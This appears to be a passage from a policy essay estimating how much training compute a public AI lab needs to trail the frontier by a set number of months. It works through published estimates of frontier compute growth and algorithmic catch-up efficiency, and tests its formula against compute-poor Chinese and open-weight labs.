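| 8 months behind | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4 months behind | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Increase in compute | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |

A lab that budgets enough compute to be eight months behind the frontier, but then has to show on the same tests that it is only four months behind, will be short of compute by these factors. Switching to an easier index won't make up the difference if the lab's purpose is to have a useful model.

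The best choice for a mandate is a lag in months behind the best publicly released model, measured by an outside body on tests that include unpublished tasks. A target in months can be used directly in the formula and keeps its meaning when the frontier speeds up. Public release dates are less informative than training dates, but anyone can check them. The unpublished tasks matter most, because a lab whose funding depends on its score has a strong incentive to train for the test.

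CAISI's method comes closest to this. CAISI chooses the benchmarks in advance, gives each model the same token limits, and fits a trend line through the record-setting models, so the result depends less on the date of any single release. But only two of its nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro were held out, and it tests only a few models a year. A funder could ask its national institute to use the same method with more private tasks, weighted towards the lab's purpose, and to replace tests that the best models have nearly solved. The ECI or the Progress Index would still be useful for tracking progress between evaluations, as long as nobody mixes their estimates in months with the official ones.

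The mandate also has to specify when the lag is measured. If the lab releases a model every six months and each is six months behind at release, the lab's lag grows from six months to twelve before each new release and averages nine. For the lag to average six months, each model would have to be three months behind at release, which takes twice as much compute per run at the slow rate and three times as much at the fast rate.

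## How fast frontier training compute is growing

If the frontier growth rate, g, is 2.5 instead of 5, a lab that stays twelve months behind needs twice the share of the frontier's compute. The leading companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so nearly every figure for g is based on outsiders' estimates.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

The most direct method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* starts from the hardware:

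training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 V100-days, the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. A V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 30% utilisation, training would have used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

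If the developer has described the model but not the hardware, researchers can count the operations instead:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

During training, a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction for each token, and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the total.

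Outsiders often lack the facts needed to calculate training compute directly for the most important closed models. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models for which both are known. It estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus this way. A model trained with unusually good methods will appear to have used more compute than it did, so the estimate mixes the effects of compute and methods, which a follower needs to keep separate.

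Epoch AI calls a compute estimate "confident" if it could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if by a factor of 10, and "speculative" if by a factor of about 30. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. If g is 5, even a threefold error equals eight months of growth. Fitting a trend to dozens of models averages out many of these errors, but not an error shared by all the recent models. If the estimates for 2025 were three times too low and those for 2020 were right, the measured g would be 4 when the true g was 5.

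### The trend since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The compute of the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold in that time.

Comparing two well-known models gives a rough check on the growth rate. GPT-3 (May 2020) took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 5 × 10^26, which is growth by a factor of 4.2 a year. GPT-3 used far more compute than other models of its day, so starting from it somewhat understates the rate.

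Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because Epoch doesn't have all three figures for every model. Utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models. Since 2020 training runs have lengthened more slowly, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If the leaders stopped lengthening their runs and nothing else changed, a g of 5 would fall to 3.6.

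### Whether the trend still holds

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release. Based on the trend, someone should have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then.

A shortage of chips is a good explanation for why nobody did a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI began that year with about 500,000 chips and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments.

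It could also improve its models with less compute by using a new kind of post-training based on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Before September 2024, post-training typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could then scale up compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further scaling would make the whole run much larger. This is why Epoch AI expected the old trend to resume.

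Compute used for reinforcement learning on the released model counts towards g, but compute used for experiments doesn't. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

By 2026, chip shortages no longer ruled out a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023), of which 200,000 would have been 12%. The largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, now has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in under three weeks.

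The most detailed public estimates for recent models come from Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. Nesov assumes that each company pre-trains its largest model for three months at 40% utilisation, then works out from data-centre capacity which chips it could have used:

| Year of model | Assumed hardware | Pre-training compute | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | |
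| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10^26 | 9.5 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^26 | 3 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2 |
| 2027 | Blackwell chips drawing 1 gigawatt | 6 × 10^27 | 4.6 |
| 2028 | Blackwell chips drawing 3 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 | 3.3 |

Nesov thinks the 2026 figure probably describes Anthropic's Mythos and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* reaches about the same figure from 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, but this isn't independent evidence because the parameter count was inferred from the compute. A better clue in the same discussion is Elon Musk's claim that xAI is training a model with 10 trillion total parameters. If an eighth of them are active and the model is trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, the run takes 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. SpaceX,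 which now owns xAI, said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May.

I expect that at least one run above 10^27 FLOP has taken place by now, and Grok 4's place at the top of the list probably reflects what companies disclose. Epoch AI notes that it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Companies rarely correct outsiders, and when they do, they usually give only an upper limit. For example, Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

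Undisclosed runs don't fully explain the shortfall from the fivefold trend, though. Nesov's figures grow by an average of 4x a year from 2023 to 2026, and by only 2.5x a year from 2024 to 2026. They also assume that the leaders switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers after 2023, which doubles the number of operations an H100 performs per second. Epoch AI's method counts both kinds of operation equally. Without that one-time doubling, the average since 2023 is 3.1x a year.

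### The largest models and the best ones

A follower has to match the most capable model, which isn't always the largest. In September 2025, Epoch AI found that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. That is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Nesov instead estimates that the pre-training behind o3 used nearly ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, so the difference between these growth rates is quite uncertain.

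If Mythos did take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 60 times as much as GPT-4, the best models made up most of the difference in less than a year. For a lab that switched its target from a 2025 model to Mythos, the target's training compute would have grown far more than fivefold. Over several years the two measures should grow at similar rates, because a company has little reason to keep paying for very large runs that don't produce its best models. Their growth can differ widely in a single year, so a lab should estimate the compute of the particular model it plans to match.

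### Checking the trend against total compute

A final run can grow only if the company gets more compute or gives a larger part of it to that run:

g = growth in the company's compute × growth in the share used for the final run

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so for training compute to grow fivefold a year (g = 5), the final training run's share would have to grow by a factor of 1.25 a year. That share has room to grow, since a three-month run on 200,000 chips would use about 3% of the annual compute of a company with 1.7 million chips.

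OpenAI's compute for research and development grew more slowly than its total compute, because serving customers took a larger part in 2025 than in 2024, leaving about half for research and development. Spending on research and development compute rose from $5 billion to $9 billion, a factor of 1.8, which implies about 2.7 times as much computation if each dollar bought 1.5 times as much. At that rate, final training runs could grow fivefold a year only if their share of research compute almost doubled every year. That share was about 10% in 2024, so this could continue for three or four years at most.

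OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. With the same improvement in chips, that would buy 4.5 times as much computation. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, and if OpenAI pays that increase on all its compute, the factor drops to 3.5. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which gives a factor of 4.6 to 6. Anthropic could therefore sustain a g of about 5 for now without giving its final training runs a larger share of its compute.

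The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than either company's. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant, and they may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### What could slow it down

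Longer runs are the part of the growth most likely to end soon. A company that wants to finish a model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. Suppose the run lasts T years and can use only what was available on its first day. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, then

value of the run ∝ T · e^(−rT)

which is highest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve threefold a year and chips by 1.35, so r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, runs would reach this limit in about May 2027, though Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

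The limit is shorter if methods improve faster. If they improve tenfold a year, the same formula gives 4.6 months, which some companies may already have reached. Companies can add new chips during a run, which makes a long run less of a disadvantage than the formula assumes, but changing the training method halfway through is much harder. Once runs stop getting longer, the leaders need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

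For a while they can get those chips by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. World capacity has more recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate their share would reach 80% in a little over three years. After that, g can't stay far above the growth of world supply unless final runs take up a growing share of each company's compute.

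According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, supply in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and by the advanced packaging that joins the two, rather than by the processors themselves. Large sites are also slow to build. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to overtake Colossus 2 before October 2027. Companies can spread a training run across several sites, but this loses some efficiency.

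A shortage of money seems less likely to stop the leaders in the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, at 8.5% interest.

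The longer-term problem is cost. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once the leaders can no longer take a larger share, fourfold growth would require AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

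Training text may also run short. Nesov assumes 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, while the 2028 model in the table would ideally use 900 trillion. Developers could still do larger runs by repeating data or building larger models, but each extra operation would improve the model less.

### Three values for planning

A low value of g is 2.5, the growth in new chip capacity. Frontier training compute would grow at this rate if the leading companies could no longer increase their share of the world's compute, and the rate matches Nesov's estimates for 2024 to 2026. The high value is 5, the trend since 2020. Epoch AI's range goes up to 6, but company compute is growing about fourfold a year, so sustaining that rate would require the share of a company's compute used for final training runs to grow by half every year.

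My central value is growth of 4x per year, which matches the recent growth of OpenAI's compute, the average of Nesov's estimates since 2023, and the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The table gives the compute share for a lab twelve months behind, assuming no knowledge delay.

| Frontier growth rate | No efficiency gain (c = 1) | Slow (c = 3) | Fast (c = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (g = 2.5) | 40% | 13% | 2.5% |
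| Central (g = 4) | 25% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| High (g = 5) | 20% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

The earlier examples used g = 5. Using the central value instead raises the required share by 25% for a twelve-month lag, 12% for six months and 6% for three. With a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP and the slow efficiency rate, a lab twelve months behind needs 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.7 × 10^25. Slower frontier growth raises the share a follower needs today, but it also means the compute the follower needs grows more slowly in later years. Going from the high to the low value of g only doubles the twelve-month share, whereas going across the range of published estimates of c changes it by a factor of 20.

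## How fast the compute needed to catch up is falling

Estimates of the catch-up efficiency rate, c, differ much more than estimates of frontier growth. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress speed up by itself. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities.

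### Catching up and moving ahead

Anyone can estimate the catch-up rate, c, from release dates, test scores and training compute if developers disclose enough about their models. The frontier efficiency rate, a, is harder to measure because someone would have to scale up last year's methods until they matched this year's best model, and nobody has a reason to pay for that. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

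Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's estimate of c, gives reasons why either rate could be higher. c could be higher because followers can train on data that the leading model generated, and they know from the start that the capability is achievable. But a could be higher if extra compute alone brings the leaders diminishing returns, because better methods would then matter more at the frontier. Distillation is the clearest difference between the two rates. Epoch AI points out that a company whose largest run took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to make cheaper versions of its models, but can't use it to train a better model with another 10^25 FLOP.

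In the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues analysed, progress shared by all developers multiplied the value of compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. Over a similar period, the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro (15% after correcting for guessing) fell much more, by 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. If both falls took from January 2023 to March 2025, they were about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Because the score is so low, the higher figure mostly describes very small models catching up with weak ones.

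A follower has to reproduce a capability that already exists, so its formula should use c. Setting c close to a is still a sensible pessimistic assumption for a lab that can't train on the leaders' outputs.

### The record since 2012

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and others published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts, given each model's size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this estimate, rounded to between 2 and 6.

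This estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reasoning techniques that arrived in 2024. It also assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Ho has since written for Epoch AI that this assumption is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low. With updated data, the 95% interval is 1.5 to 64.

The estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but together the improvements reduced compute by a factor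 of only 7.9, because their effects partly overlap.

The size of the run mattered much more for one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one piece at a time. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which process many pieces in parallel. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A further reduction by a factor of 3.7 came from the discovery in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

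Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolate a long way, from LSTM runs of less than 10^17 FLOP to the 2023 runs of about 10^22 FLOP, but their experiments do show the gain increasing with scale.

A follower can't gain again from the switch to Transformers, because the frontier model it wants to match is already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept the same design and only trained larger models each year, efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against earlier Transformers. In that case, a lab trying to match last year's model would have a c of 1 and would gain only from the growth of frontier runs. The historical rate of about 3 is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a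 follower can save today, and comparisons between recent models are more useful.

### Comparing released models

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 for c depends on k, which is how much capability rises with compute. They measured k on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the training method stayed the same within each generation. This gave a c of 5 for Llama 1, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, and they couldn't explain why the last was so different. Estimating k from all their models at once gave a c of 2.7, but this method is known to be biased towards low values.

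Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, by sorting them into narrow bands of capability and tracking the least compute anyone had needed so far to reach each band. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. Each band contained only 6 to 12 models, and the researchers consider the results quite unreliable. The factor was only 2 in the two bands with the most capable models, and a slower decline there would make it harder for a lab to stay close to the frontier. A third approach, a simple regression of capability on compute and release date, gave a factor of 20 per year, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression.

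Scher used the direct approach with more recent data, Epoch AI's compute estimates, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For the 30-point level, Scher started with the 31 models that scored at least 30 and had a reasonably good compute estimate, then kept only those that used less compute than every earlier one. This left five models, released between December 2024 and September 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their training compute falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, or a factor of 16.6. The yearly figure is an extrapolation, because the five models cover only eight and a half months, in which the line falls about sevenfold.

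Scher repeated this for twelve levels and got rates from 2.1 to about 30,000, with a median of 16. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57, which the post's title rounds up to 60. That average depends heavily on the 45-point level, which produced the rate of 30,000, and would be 25 without it. Taking earlier studies into account as well, Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

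As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. That took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including an extra 10% for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better on the tests with about one-eleventh of the compute, 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the faster estimate. But this is only one pair, and Scher chose it partly because both models were near the best efficiency of their time.

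### Objections to the fast estimates

One commenter thought Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving Scher's results. Both models have a reputation for wasting compute, which suggests that later models could beat them easily. The commenter wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the average changed a lot when two models were removed, and preferred the median. The analysis also omitted OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, because Scher had no good estimate of its compute. If a missing model came earlier and used less compute, the true line starts lower and falls less steeply.

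Errors in the compute estimates also push c upwards. The method picks the model with the least compute at each level, so it tends to select models whose compute estimates are too low. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year until Scher corrected a few wrong database entries.

The commenter's other main objection was that newer developers train more for the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect by comparing models' results on benchmarks that large developers had publicised with their results on other benchmarks. On their capability scale, models came out 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, which is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in training compute but could be due to chance. If the newer models got all of that advantage, a c of 16 measured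 over one year would really be 8.

Compute can also move from training to use, because reasoning models generate much more text before they answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took an eleventh of the training compute of the older Qwen model, but it generated about 60 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the tests cost $3.40 with the old model and about $38 with the new one, eleven times as much.

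Scher replied that this matters little for dangerous uses, where each task costs little anyway, citing a study in which AI agents produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter answered that running costs do matter for ordinary economic uses. The commenter's argument is the stronger one in the case of a public lab, which may have to serve a whole country, but the extra cost is an operating expense and doesn't change the size of the lab's training run.

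By the end, the commenter agreed that 3 was too low for c and thought 16 to 26 was reasonable, or slightly high, as a measure of progress on benchmarks. The commenter still expected real progress in catching up to be slower.

### What the gains consist of

It isn't obvious how methods could have improved tenfold every year. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If methods had improved that fast, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the designs of the two models are not very different.

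In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes attributes only a small part of the measured gains to better learning algorithms. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction to model size, improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The estimate in an earlier version was three- to fivefold. Byrnes raised it after commenters listed techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested because their study stops in 2023.

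Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to training data. Developers pay experts to write examples, filter out poor text, and use large models to generate training data for small ones. Beren Millidge makes the same argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* and considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain.

Byrnes tests this explanation on nanochat, Karpathy's cheap reproduction of GPT-2, and divides up the roughly 600-fold fall in cost over seven years as follows:

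| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These are guesses, meant to show that the total is plausible. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 in seven years, so c is only 1.7.

Two experiments with small models found similar rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP on combinations of the best-known public training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Going from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and going from the oldest methods to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year.

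Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. With the data held fixed, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year, or 2.2-fold after roughly accounting for better data. Gundlach doubts that most progress comes from better data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of text many times, so some of the apparent gain comes from having more text and using it properly. Improving the quality of a fixed amount of text may have reduced the compute needed by only two- to fourfold in total.

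The comparisons of released models give rates of about 10 to 16, much higher than the 1.6 to 2.2 from these experiments. Post-training and synthetic data probably account for much of the gap, because neither experiment includes them. Some of it may also come from larger gains at larger scale and from training for benchmarks. The experiments are also tiny. A public lab's run of 10^26 FLOP would be ten million times as large as Patel and Han's largest run, and they think careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

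A follower can't get all of these gains for free. Published algorithms cost nothing to copy, but expert data costs money, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI. Generating synthetic data takes compute that the usual figures for training compute don't include. Distillation can save a lot of compute but requires access to a stronger model. A lab that plans on a c of 10 or more has to budget for data as well as chips.

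### Scher's forecast for September 2026

Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 points on the Intelligence Index with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 times the predicted amount. The predicted compute could train a model with 3 billion active parameters on 10.5 trillion tokens, and is about a quarter of what was used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B.

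Nobody can score the forecast as Scher worded it, because Artificial Analysis changed the index. Version 4.0 used harder tests, and the top models scored 50 or below, down from 73 on the previous version, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed one and changed the weights. The best model of any size, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 in the 6 August update, and another version followed in September. A score of 65 was the level of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp when Scher wrote, but in August 2026 no model reached it.

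It would be unfair to count the forecast as a failure for that reason, because the target had changed. Scoring it properly would require testing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the small models of 2026 on the same version of the index, and knowing the small models' training compute.

The commenter had predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. That interval lay entirely inside Scher's, so even a clean result would have done little to show who was right. A future forecast should name a model to match instead of a score, so that it can still be checked if the tests change.

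### Large runs and short lags

The formula uses the same c for every lab and every lag, but the evidence suggests that c varies with both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. In the extreme case it describes, capability stops rising if compute stops growing, even if algorithms keep improving.

The comparison of LSTMs with Transformers gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Epoch AI estimates the gain at 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16, so it grew roughly with the 0.4th power of compute. If a new method behaved the same way, a lab with a quarter of the leaders' compute would get a little over half of their gain from it, and a lab with a fiftieth would get about a fifth. Most new methods seem to depend much less on scale than this, and some tricks work only for small models. A follower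 six months behind, with roughly a tenth to a quarter of the frontier's compute, should therefore lose little. A follower a year or more behind could lose more, because savings measured at the frontier may not apply in full to its own run.

The highest and lowest rates both come from small models. Mertens and colleagues found an 8,000-fold reduction from small developers reaching a low score, while the reduction was less than twofold a year in the experiments with 10^19 FLOP. The rates probably differ because released models can specialise, learn from stronger models and train for the test, and the experimental models did none of this. Neither figure is a good guide for a general-purpose training run of 10^26 FLOP.

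The length of the lag matters for another reason. In Scher's data, three levels have a record of more than two years, and they give rates of 9, 11 and 16. The levels with records of about a year or less give 17 to 30,000, leaving out the top three, for which Scher had only two models each. Progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived, but the same pattern would appear if the first model to reach a level was often wasteful. Suppose that followers can save a factor of 3 at once by avoiding the first developer's waste, and that methods then improve fivefold a year:

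saving after L years = 3 × 5^L

| Time since the first model | Total saving | Apparent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 | 400 |
| 1 year | 15 | 15 |
| 2 years | 75 | 8.7 |

The underlying rate is 5 throughout, but a researcher who looked only at the first three months would report a rate of 400. The same error is possible with real models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year.

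A lab that wants to stay three months behind therefore can't infer a yearly rate from such short comparisons. It also can't count on the immediate saving, because the next model it has to match may already be efficient.

### A range for planning

The table below lists the main estimates. Those in the upper part mostly measure methods and data that any developer could use, and those in the lower part compare the models that developers released.

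| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements in pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, small runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach | GPT-2-sized models, including data, 2019 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023 to 2024 | 3 |
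| Mertens and colleagues | Least compute for a modest score, major developers | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Frontier models since 2023, without distilled ones | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Least compute at each capability | 10 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute at each capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57 |

For a follower, a reasonable low value of c is 3, and the high value is 16, Scher's median. The low value is close to what shared methods have delivered, so it suits a lab with little access to distillation or expensive data. A follower's plan fails if c is lower than expected, but regulators have to worry about c being higher, so they have good reason to consider the full published range, which goes up to 60. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on training compute stop working once small, unmonitored clusters can train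 dangerous models.

A central value of 8 for c is half of Scher's median, to allow for training on benchmarks, wasteful first models and compute that has moved from training to use. It lies between the 6 of Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI's best guess of 10. Ho and colleagues found only a twofold reduction in two bands, which is a reason not to choose a higher value. The choice of 8 is a judgement, because no study has measured c on unpublished tests with known training compute at frontier scale.

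With the central value for frontier growth, g = 4, a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP and no knowledge delay, a follower's final training run would need the following compute:

| Catch-up efficiency | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 3) | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^26 | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Central (c = 8) | 4.2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| High (c = 16) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

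A lab that assumes c = 8 and plans to be twelve months behind the frontier will end up almost 17 months behind if c is actually 3, and ten months behind if it is 16. If the lab plans to be six months behind, the same errors put it 8.4 or 5 months behind. A lab whose work would be pointless if it arrived late should therefore secure enough compute for c = 3 and keep any it doesn't use for a second attempt.

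## Testing the formula on labs with a tenth of the compute

Many Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models already try to follow the frontier, as a public lab might, with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI calls them "compute-poor". Outsiders have measured how far behind these labs are, so we can test the formula on them.

Without a knowledge delay, a compute share of one tenth gives a lag of

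L = ln(10) / ln(g · c)

With g = 5, the growth rate since 2020, the lags are:

| Catch-up efficiency | No delay | Delay of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 10 months | 11 months |
| c = 8 | 7.5 months | 9 months |
| c = 16 | 6 months | 8 months |
| c = 60 | 5 months | 7 months |

Most measured lags fall between three and eight months. The formula gives lags in the upper half of that range, as long as c is well above 3. It doesn't give three or four months for any value of c in the table.

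Running the calculation backwards gives the value of c that each lag implies. For a lag of L years, g · c = 10^(1/L). At eight months this is about 32, so with g = 5, c is about 6. The implied c rises to 20 at six months, 200 at four months and 2,000 at three months. A c of 200 is at the top of Scher's 80% interval, and nobody has proposed 2,000 as a lasting rate. With g = 4, an eight-month lag implies a c of 8, which matches the central value for planning, but this is partly luck because the tenfold gap is only a round number.

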